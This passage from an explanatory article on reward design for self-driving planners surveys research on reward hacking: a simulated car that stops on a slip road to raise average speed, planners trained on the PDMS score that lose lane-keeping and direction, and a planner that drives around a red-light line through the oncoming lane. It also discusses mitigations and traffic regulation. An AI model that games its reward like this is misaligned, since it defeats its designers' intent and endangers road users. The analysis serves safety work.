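If a driving score counts progress and collisions but not comfort, the theorem predicts that the planner will give up comfort for progress until it reaches a physical limit, such as the grip of the tyres. Passengers would hate that ride, but the limit would keep the loss finite. The assumption that attributes always compete is also doubtful for driving. Going the wrong way down a lane doesn't usually get a car to its destination sooner, so a planner may have no reason to do it even if the score ignores direction.

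Adding a term to the score can also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which rewarding an intermediate step makes the best-scoring policy stay at that step, even though the reward is only a twentieth as large as the one for the final goal.

### Why more training can make things worse

Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law with geometry. They represent each policy as a point whose position depends on how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward function favours one direction. Training moves the policy in the direction favoured by the proxy reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the intended goal, returns on both the proxy and the intended goal rise at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can only move along that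 side, which may take it away from the intended goal.

For example, let a planner gain $p$ points of progress and $c$ points of clearance from other road users, where neither can fall below 0 and $2p + c$ can't exceed 14. The intended goal is $p + c$, but the designer writes $3p + c$. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to gain 3 points of progress for each point of clearance, until the planner reaches the limit:

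| Stage | Progress | Clearance | Proxy | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the limit | 6 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| End of training | 7 | 0 | 21 | 7 |

After reaching the limit, the planner loses 2 points of clearance for each further point of progress it gains. The proxy score still rises, but the driving gets worse.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated goals and proxies. It appeared in 19.3% of their 30,400 tests. The tests show that the problem is common but not inevitable, and that it is less likely when the proxy is closer to the goal. Because driving rewards aren't random, the 19.3% figure doesn't estimate how often they fail.

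### The car that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave an early demonstration with simulated traffic in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Their policy controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road, among cars that followed a model of human driving. The goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed.

Policies with small neural networks merged the car onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose 20 motorway cars and the merging car all travel at 20 m/s after a normal merge. If the merging car instead stays stopped and the other 20 drive at 25 m/s, the average speed rises to 23.8 m/s, even though the merging car's passenger never arrives.

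The team tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four settings, including epidemic policy and a video game. With five of the nine, more capable policies did worse on the intended goal. With four of those five, the behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew, so the change was hard to predict from the smaller networks.

The merging example is the team's most memorable, but it is also extreme. It was the only setting they tested in which the proxy and the goal were negatively correlated. In the other failures the correlation was positive, so a designer who checked it would have been reassured.

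### Three blind spots in PDMS

The most detailed evidence on driving comes from Zhu and colleagues, who studied the gated score PDMS in September 2026. PDMS doesn't grade a plan directly. A simulated controller, called a tracker, first drives the car along the plan, and the scoring software then measures the resulting motion:

$$\text{score} = G\big(h(m(T(u)))\big)$$

Here $u$ is the plan, $T$ is the tracker's attempt to follow it, $m$ is the set of measurements, $h$ turns the measurements into separate scores, and $G$ combines these into one number. If any stage removes the difference between two plans, both plans get the same score.

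PDMS gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. To test the effect, researchers took trajectories that followed the route and shifted them sideways into oncoming lanes, keeping the speed the same. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted trajectories that matched on everything PDMS counts. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.80 metres the wrong way, yet the average difference in PDMS was 0.00002. If PDMS had used direction as a gate, the difference would have been about 0.8.

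Those trajectories were built by hand, so they prove that the blind spot exists but not that planners use it. The team therefore compared published planners before and after reinforcement learning:

| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
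| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 |

(Qwen-Drive's change in direction is within the margin of error.)

After training on PDMS, ReCogDrive-2B scored higher on it but got worse at lane keeping and driving in the correct direction, which PDMS leaves out. The lane-keeping result may not always reflect worse driving. A car fails that check if it spends two seconds more than half a metre from the centre of its route, outside junctions, and a driver might do that to give a cyclist room. The fall in driving in the correct direction is smaller but harder to justify.

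NoRD also trained on PDMS. It improved on both, and its plans became smoother. It started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes left to fix. Its progress score rose by 0.09, but this gain is partly an artefact of the formula, because PDMS records zero progress for any drive that fails a gate and NoRD now failed fewer gates. Among the drives that passed, progress hardly changed, and its plans were on average 0.66 metres shorter.

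Nearly every drive stays within the comfort check's thresholds and gets the same credit for it. No drive can exceed the limit on sideways acceleration, because the simulated car's recorded sideways acceleration is always zero.

This leaves many plans with tied scores. The planner DiffusionDriveV2 proposes 800 plans for each scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several plans tied for the highest PDMS, with about 147 plans in a typical tie. Their planned sideways acceleration ranged from about 1 to 6.3 m/s², so a gentle bend scored no higher than a violent one.

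Thresholds can also hide changes during training. Another planner, Plan-R1, raised its score on the nuPlan simulator from 0.855 to 0.889 through reinforcement learning, while its average peak jerk along the road rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. Its comfort pass rate stayed above 99%. That jerk is still low, so passengers might not mind, but the score would not have reflected the increase even if they did.

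The tracker smooths a rough plan before the software measures it. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak acceleration along the road rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Zhu and colleagues removed at least 70% of the zigzagging from DiffusionDriveV2's plans by smoothing them, but PDMS changed by less than 0.01.

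A designer could reasonably object that passengers feel the car's motion, not its plan. Zhu and colleagues agree that a good tracker is not a fault in a benchmark. The objection is weaker if the planner is used in a car with a different controller.

### A gain that depended on the tracker

To test this, Zhu and colleagues ran each planner both with the tracker and with playback, which placed the car exactly at its planned positions. They used 288 scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in similar ones. Each test lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second. Everything else, including the recorded traffic, was the same for both methods.

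| Planner | PDMS with the tracker | PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive-2B's score by 0.218 with the tracker but lowered it by 0.236 with playback. Training cut the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the tracker, but increased it from 26 to 111 with playback.

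The trouble seems to come from repeated planning. When the team kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole test, switching to playback lowered the trained planner's score by only 0.005. When the planner made a new plan every half second, each plan tended to start faster than the previous one had called for. In an earlier set of playback tests, 83% of the trained planner's plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead, yet in 196 of 287 scenes every new plan raised the speed above the last plan's prediction. In one scene, the car went from 18 to 62 km/h in four seconds and left the road.

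This is a weaker case of reward hacking than it looks. With the tracker, the trained planners did drive better in these tests, and a real car's controller is much more like the tracker than like playback. Zhu and colleagues also say they haven't shown that training exploited the tracker's smoothing. They tested one published version of each planner, so they can't tell how much retraining would change the results. The experiment does show that a higher PDMS can depend on the controller, so engineers can't assume the gain will carry over to another vehicle.

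### Driving around the red line

Sisask and colleagues found a clearer case in August 2026 with their self-play planner from Tartu. In training, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and cars are penalised for touching the line while it is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars used that lane to drive around it and entered the junction on red.

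At the settings used for testing, the car loses 1 point for touching the line. It loses at most about 0.25 points a second for facing the wrong way, plus a smaller penalty for being away from the lane centre. A detour of a second or two therefore loses fewer points than crossing the line, and the car also reaches its next waypoint sooner than if it had waited.

But most of the planner's red-light violations happened because the training reward and the test used different rules. The team watched 110 violations in the CARLA simulator and attributed only 18, or about 16%, to reward hacking. In the other 84%, the light changed after the car had crossed the line. The training reward permits that, but CARLA records a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

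| Failure | Likely cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Drives around the red line | Loophole in the reward | Close the loophole |
| Caught in the junction when the light changes | Training and test use different rules | Make the rules match |
| Ignores a stop sign on an empty road | No reward for stopping | Add one, if stopping is required |
| Gets stuck in a tight turn | Unfamiliar road layout | Train on more varied roads |

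A raw count of stop-sign failures can be misleading. The team's map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs, so they deliberately left out a penalty for failing to stop. Of 117 violations they watched, 62% involved no vehicle that the car had to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone but in the wrong place, and only the remaining 14% were dangerous.

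Sisask and colleagues suggest closing the red-light loophole with a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. They haven't tested it, and it would need an exception for cars that entered on green. They also note that Gigaflow, the planner they were trying to reproduce, rarely ran red lights in the same simulator, even though its reward seems to have been very similar.

### Broader scores and continuous measures

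NAVSIM's extended score addresses omissions in the original score by adding driving direction and lane keeping. When Zhu and colleagues regraded existing plans with it, DiffusionDriveV2's lead over its predecessor shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, which is within the margin of error. ReCogDrive-2B still improved, from 0.834 to 0.854, because its other gains outweighed its worse lane keeping.

ReCogDrive-2B did less well on a harder version of the test, which also starts the car from altered positions. Its overall score there went from 0.278 to 0.270, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. It stayed on the road more often, but its score for smooth changes between consecutive plans fell from 0.764 to 0.329 in the original scenes. NoRD's score rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

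A broader score is better at exposing bad trade-offs, but there is less evidence that optimising it produces better driving. The best comparison involves TOAD, the planner from *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, which searches for trajectories with high predicted scores. When it searched for a high PDMS, the direction score of its top-rated trajectory fell from 0.94 to 0.91. When it searched for a high extended score, the direction score of the trajectories it chose rose slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944. However, the two versions also used different networks and weights, so the choice of score may not explain the whole difference.

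Continuous measures have even less support. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail comfort check with three continuous ones and rescored the same plans. DiffusionDriveV2 kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over its predecessor, and the ranking didn't change. A continuous comfort term would reward smoother drives, but nobody in this study trained a planner on one. It would also measure the car's motion after the tracker had smoothed it, so it could still miss rough plans.

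### Limiting the search

If too much optimisation is the problem, a designer can stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that ends training when the proxy's increase per unit of change in the policy falls below a threshold.

In the progress and clearance example, the proxy rises by about 3.2 points per unit of distance until the planner reaches the limit, then by only about 0.45. If the designer knows that the proxy's direction is at most 27 degrees from the intended one, the threshold is about 1.4. Since 0.45 is below that threshold, training stops at 6 points of progress and 2 of clearance, before the driving gets worse.

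The rule prevented every such decline in the experiments, but the average loss was between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the kind of environment. The rule also requires the designer to know how wrong the proxy might be. If the true angle is larger than assumed, the rule may offer no protection.

Stopping TOAD's search early wouldn't have helped much, because most of the fall in the direction score came in the first round. TOAD's usual penalty on trajectories far from its starting proposals worked better. After ten rounds, the trajectories chosen with this penalty had an average direction score of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for those with the highest predicted PDMS. NoRD's gains may have held up because it can only choose from a fixed list of trajectories taken from human driving, but no experiment has tested this.

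Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a stricter limit, under which the machine must not change any attribute that the score omits. In their model, this guarantees that a higher score means a better result. The limit is hard to apply to a car because a designer who could list the omitted attributes could add them to the score instead.

### Testing again after training

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep improving results by updating the proxy as conditions change, provided the machine doesn't move too fast for them to react. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a reward corrected with feedback never does worse on the intended goal than the reference policy. This guarantees a useful minimum, but it rules out reward hacking only in the weaker sense used by *Correlated Proxies*.

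Updating a reward depends on noticing that something is wrong. Pan and colleagues tried to automate this with detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. The results were uneven, and each detector had at least one task where it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Retesting by hand has the best record so far. Zhu and colleagues found the reversed gains by running trained planners under conditions that their training score didn't cover, and Sisask and colleagues found the gap beside the red line by watching recordings. Their methods suggest a practical routine for any planner that has trained on a score:

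- Measure lane direction, jerk and other quantities separately from the total.
- Repeat the test with a different controller and with a new plan at every step.
- Watch a sample of the failures and sort them by cause before changing the reward.

Testing planners with new checks finds faults but doesn't fix them, and it takes time after every round of training. If engineers keep choosing whichever planner does best on the new checks, those checks become targets too and can become less useful as tests, so it makes sense to keep some of them out of both training and selection.

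## What regulators ask for, and where it conflicts with what passengers want

Regulations limit what a planner may do for its passengers, though they don't specify its reward function. Some rules contain numbers that engineers can copy into a formula. Others, such as the requirement to drive as safely as a careful and competent human, leave engineers to choose the numbers.

Regulators and passengers often want the same thing. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that when the government asked what careful and competent driving looks like, people's answers included smooth driving without harsh braking or cornering. Regulators and passengers conflict mostly over travel time, because speed limits, stop signs and solid lines slow a passenger down even when nobody is in danger.

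### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely" and "legally". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the government must judge using published principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. "Legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

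An engineer could write the second test as a constraint, like the risk limit in the school example, but the Act doesn't give a number for it.

The Act is stricter once the car is on the road. A single infraction is then enough for the government to fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation. A fine alone would work like a weight in a sum. If the fine is £10,000 and one illegal overtake in 1,000 leads to a fine, each illegal overtake costs the company £10 on average, so the company gains by breaking the law whenever getting past is worth more than £10. The threat of suspension is much harder to weigh against the benefit of overtaking in this way.

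The government can also order a company to compensate road users for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" caused by an infraction. A company could therefore have to pay for annoying other drivers, but CaRL's reward had no term for courtesy.

These parts of the Act were not yet in force in June 2026. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

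In June 2026, the Department for Transport published ten draft principles for automated vehicles, including obeying traffic law, responding early to hazards and driving predictably. Another is that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so greater safety for passengers wouldn't justify extra danger to cyclists. The department considered a principle on passenger wellbeing but left that to other parts of the regulatory system.

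The standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some people still think it is too low for a machine. When an earlier government proposed it, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. The department rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one it could measure, and partly because it expected a higher standard to delay cars that would make roads safer.

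### European limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. Engineers can translate several of its requirements directly:

| Requirement | What it means for a planner |
|---|---|
| Give the highest priority to protecting human life | Put safety at the top of a priority order |
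| Don't rank lives outside the vehicle below lives inside it | Give a pedestrian's life at least the weight of a passenger's |
| Don't weight people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable | Leave out terms such as age and sex |
| With standing or unbelted passengers, keep horizontal acceleration within 2.4 m/s² and jerk within 5 m/s³, though emergencies may justify more | Add two limits with an exception |
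| Aim for about one death per ten million hours of operation (indicative) | Limit the total risk |

Taken literally, the first requirement would keep the car parked, as would any strict priority order that puts safety first. The last requirement provides the threshold that such an order needs. At 50 km/h, this threshold equals one death per 500 million km, which is about 70 times as strict as the break-even point for the $20 trip in the earlier calculation. The threshold is only a suggestion, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk.

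The second requirement rules out a planner that considers only the risk to people on board. It is less clear whether the requirement also rules out a planner that adds up everyone's risk and so gives a cyclist less room when the car is full. That planner gives every life equal weight, but the cyclist is worse off because more people are in the car.

A shuttle bus could stay within the legal acceleration limit and still give its passengers an unpleasant ride. In the pulse experiment described earlier, participants called forward acceleration "bad" once it reached 1.23 m/s², about half the limit.

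The Commission also made one trade-off between passengers and other road users explicit. When a vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is above a threshold. The published thresholds match this formula:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the hardest braking the rule assumes, $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles $\beta$ is 6 m/s². With standing or unbelted passengers it is only 2.4, so the thresholds are much higher:

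| Closing speed | Standing or unbelted passengers | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.74 s | 0.48 s |
| 30 km/h | 1.90 s | 0.94 s |
| 60 km/h | 3.63 s | 1.64 s |

Under the Commission's rule, an automated car with belted passengers has to avoid a car that cuts in with a closing speed of 30 km/h and 1.5 seconds to spare, but a bus with standing passengers doesn't. When the danger is to a pedestrian or cyclist, the rule assumes braking of 6 m/s² even if passengers are standing. In effect, the Commission accepts more risk of hitting a car to keep standing passengers from falling, but not more risk of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

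### Global rules and American recalls

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are much less numerical than the European ones. One draft, described in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), states, for example, that the system "shall not cause a collision". It sets no numerical performance thresholds and instead requires manufacturers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

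A related UN regulation also uses the standard of a competent and careful human driver. According to a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation will take effect in early 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

Manufacturers will have some freedom in how they interpret the standard. The UK government's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that each manufacturer explain its own method, which could compare the car with a model of a good driver or check it against a list of behaviours. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with quite different reward weights.

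In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. Sidley notes that no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving in March 2026, and that the UN rules would not automatically change US law. Federal regulators can order a recall for a safety defect, but by then the cars are already on the road. A recall can require a company to remove a behaviour without specifying what the reward function should contain.

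### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

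By then, a collision was imminent, and KPBS (2019) reports that the software's braking system was not designed to avoid one at that point. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber said the two systems were incompatible. The person at the wheel was supposed to step in but was looking away from the road.

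The timing made a large difference. At the speed limit of 45 mph, or about 20 m/s, a car is 80 metres away four seconds before impact. It can stop in time by braking steadily at 2.5 m/s², which is uncomfortable but not violent. At 1.2 seconds, it is only 24 metres away. Braking immediately at 6 m/s² can't stop it in time, but would roughly halve the impact speed, from 72 to 38 km/h. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

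The limit on emergency braking in the Tempe case was a design decision, and such limits spare the people on board from violent stops at false alarms. That doesn't show that the company chose a smooth ride over a pedestrian's life. The NTSB's findings also aren't evidence of reward hacking, because they describe what the software did, not how it scored its options.

Different weights might not have saved her either. A planner that follows the braking threshold $c/C$ brakes only if it predicts that braking will reduce the chance of a crash. If it doesn't predict that a pedestrian will cross the vehicle's path, the predicted reduction is zero, and no crash penalty is large enough to make it brake. Weights that favoured braking more could have helped only after the software detected the emergency.

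### Why miles per disengagement is a weak measure

A popular measure of progress, miles driven per *disengagement*, also improves when operators are inattentive, as Uber's was. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test, and California has collected reports of them from companies that test there. The figure is easy to compare, but it is misleading when an operator never looks at the road and so rarely takes over.

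The figure also depends heavily on where a company tests. Suppose car A disengages once every 1,000 miles in cities and once every 20,000 miles on motorways. Car B is twice as bad on both:

| | City miles | Motorway miles | Expected disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9.05 | 1,105 |
| Car B | 1,000 | 9,000 | 2.9 | 3,448 |

Car B looks three times better because it spent most of its time on easy roads. A route planner rewarded for this number would avoid cities, and a manager rewarded for it might tell operators to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer is dangerous because test operators are there to take over early.

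The disengagement count also doesn't record severity. Taking over to avoid a child counts the same as taking over because the car has stopped behind a parked van. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so the measure can't track its safety. Disengagements are still useful to engineers who study them one at a time, since each may reveal a fault before it causes a crash.

### Rolling stops and slow cyclists

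A more ordinary conflict between law and convenience arises when a car rolls slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, which saves its passengers a few seconds and usually hurts nobody. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) cites a firmware update that disabled a "rolling stop" function in Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, software that can steer, brake and accelerate.

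The separate function suggests that this behaviour was a deliberate product decision by Tesla rather than a loophole that a planner learned during training. It is unknown how the software weighed saving a few seconds against obeying the law, and makers rarely publish their reward functions.

Suryana and colleagues examine another case, in which Tesla's software stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal, and a human driver overtook anyway. In their simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

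They score each option from the point of view of three people. The policymaker cares about the solid line, the driver about time, and the cyclist about space and not having a car close behind for long. At each moment, each person gives a score between 0 and 1:

| Person | Score at one moment |
|---|---|
| Policymaker | 1 on the car's own side of the line, $e^{-0.2x}$ when it is $x$ metres over |
| Driver | 1 at first, then $e^{-0.2t}$ after following for $t$ seconds too long |
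| Cyclist | $e^{-0.2(g+s)}$ when the car is $g$ metres too close and has followed for $s$ seconds too long |

Averaging each person's scores over the whole manoeuvre gives $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$. The total for a trajectory $T$ is

$$S(T) = B(w)\,\big(w_1F_1(T) + w_2F_2(T) + w_3F_3(T)\big)$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1. The balance factor $B$ is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone:

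$$B(w) = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}\right)\min_i \frac{w_i}{w_i^*}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $w_i^*$ are the ideal weights, normally equal. $B$ is 1 when the weights are ideal and 0 when anyone has a weight of 0. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it comes to 0.40. (The paper prints 0.487.)

With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the largest gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind.

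Small changes in the weights could switch the choice abruptly. These invented scores show how:

| Option | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total, equal weights | Total, cyclist's weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 | **0.873** | 0.861 |
| Large gap | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.863 | **0.867** |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.633 | 0.620 |

(The totals leave out $B$, and the other two weights in the last column are 0.3 each.) The switch happens when the cyclist's weight crosses 0.375, where the two passes score equally under the formula. Switching there hardly changes the score but matters a great deal to the cyclist, and nobody can say whether the right weight is 0.36 or 0.39.

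The balance factor $B$ doesn't help with this. For any given weights, it multiplies every option's score by the same number, so it can't change which option wins. It can only discourage a designer from choosing lopsided weights. Suryana and colleagues nevertheless say that designers who want to put the law first may sometimes need to adjust $B$ as well as the weights.

The formulas for the three people also contain their own weights. For the cyclist, each second of following for too long counts as much as each metre by which the car is too close. Five seconds of unwanted following lowers the score to 0.37, while a pass 1 metre too close lowers it only to 0.82. This probably helps explain why staying behind did so badly. Nobody asked cyclists, many of whom might prefer a car following them to one passing too close.

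Similarly, a car that spends 4 seconds of a 20-second manoeuvre 1 metre over the solid line gets a score of 0.96 from the policymaker, though a police officer would be more likely to treat this as an illegal overtake than as near-full compliance. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people see compliance as all or nothing, and say that their framework reveals such conflicts and isn't an endorsement of breaking the law.

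Lawmakers could remove this conflict with an exception for overtaking very slow cyclists when the road is clear. The planner would then not need to weigh obeying the law against saving the driver's time, and a minimum passing gap could protect the cyclist regardless of the reward weights.

### Should regulators set the weights?

The best reason to involve regulators is that cyclists aren't the taxi company's customers. The company earns money from passengers who want to arrive quickly and comfortably, and it may lose them to a competitor whose cars wait less. People outside the car have no such influence, but a public body can take their interests into account and answer for its choice.

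A reward weight fixed by law would mean little, because its effect depends on the rest of the formula. Regulators would have to standardise everything, down to the length of the time step. Limits in physical units work better, because 30 centimetres or 6 m/s² means the same thing in every planner.

Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could use a framework like theirs to check planned trajectories without seeing a company's source code. That would help them spot a planner that regularly favours its passengers. Like inverse reinforcement learning, the check would not give them the planner's exact weights.

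A planner earns no reward for doing better than a limit requires, so it may operate right at the limit. A limit also doesn't address dangers that the people who set it overlooked, much as Uber's designers overlooked pedestrians outside crosswalks.

### Or judge only the results?

Regulators could instead let companies decide how their cars drive and hold them to their safety records. Textbooks similarly advise reward designers to reward the outcome they want rather than a particular way of achieving it. People care far more about whether a cyclist gets hurt than about whether the car kept a particular distance, and a company might find a safer way of driving that no regulator would have thought to require.

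The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver than with human drivers. Waymo also reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists, which suggests that people outside the cars benefited too. A separate comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. However, this evidence covers only one company and compares its cars with drivers in general, a lower bar than Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

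Deaths are harder to judge because they are rare. At the human rate cited earlier, about one fatal accident per 30 million miles, only about two would be expected in the distance Waymo covered. The European target is stricter than the human rate. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the target, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, five and a half years.

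That fleet size is realistic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles capped registrations of each type at 1,500 per year. The Commission is now lifting the cap, starting with cars that park themselves.

The Department for Transport rejected a numerical safety target for similar reasons. A new company has too little driving data when it applies for authorisation, crash rates vary between types of road, and collision statistics arrive only after people have been hurt. The department therefore plans to test behaviours before cars go into service and monitor results every year afterwards.

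This combination is better than either approach alone because behaviour tests can stop an obviously dangerous planner before it hurts anyone, and results can reveal what the tests missed. Passengers could still choose a gentler or quicker ride within limits that protect people outside the car, as in the research planners with adjustable styles.

A good safety record is evidence about the planner that produced it. If a company has 50 million safe miles and then raises the reward weight on speed to shorten passengers' trips, the record is weaker evidence about how the changed planner will drive. Regulators could require companies to report such changes and repeat the behaviour tests, even if the weights stay secret.
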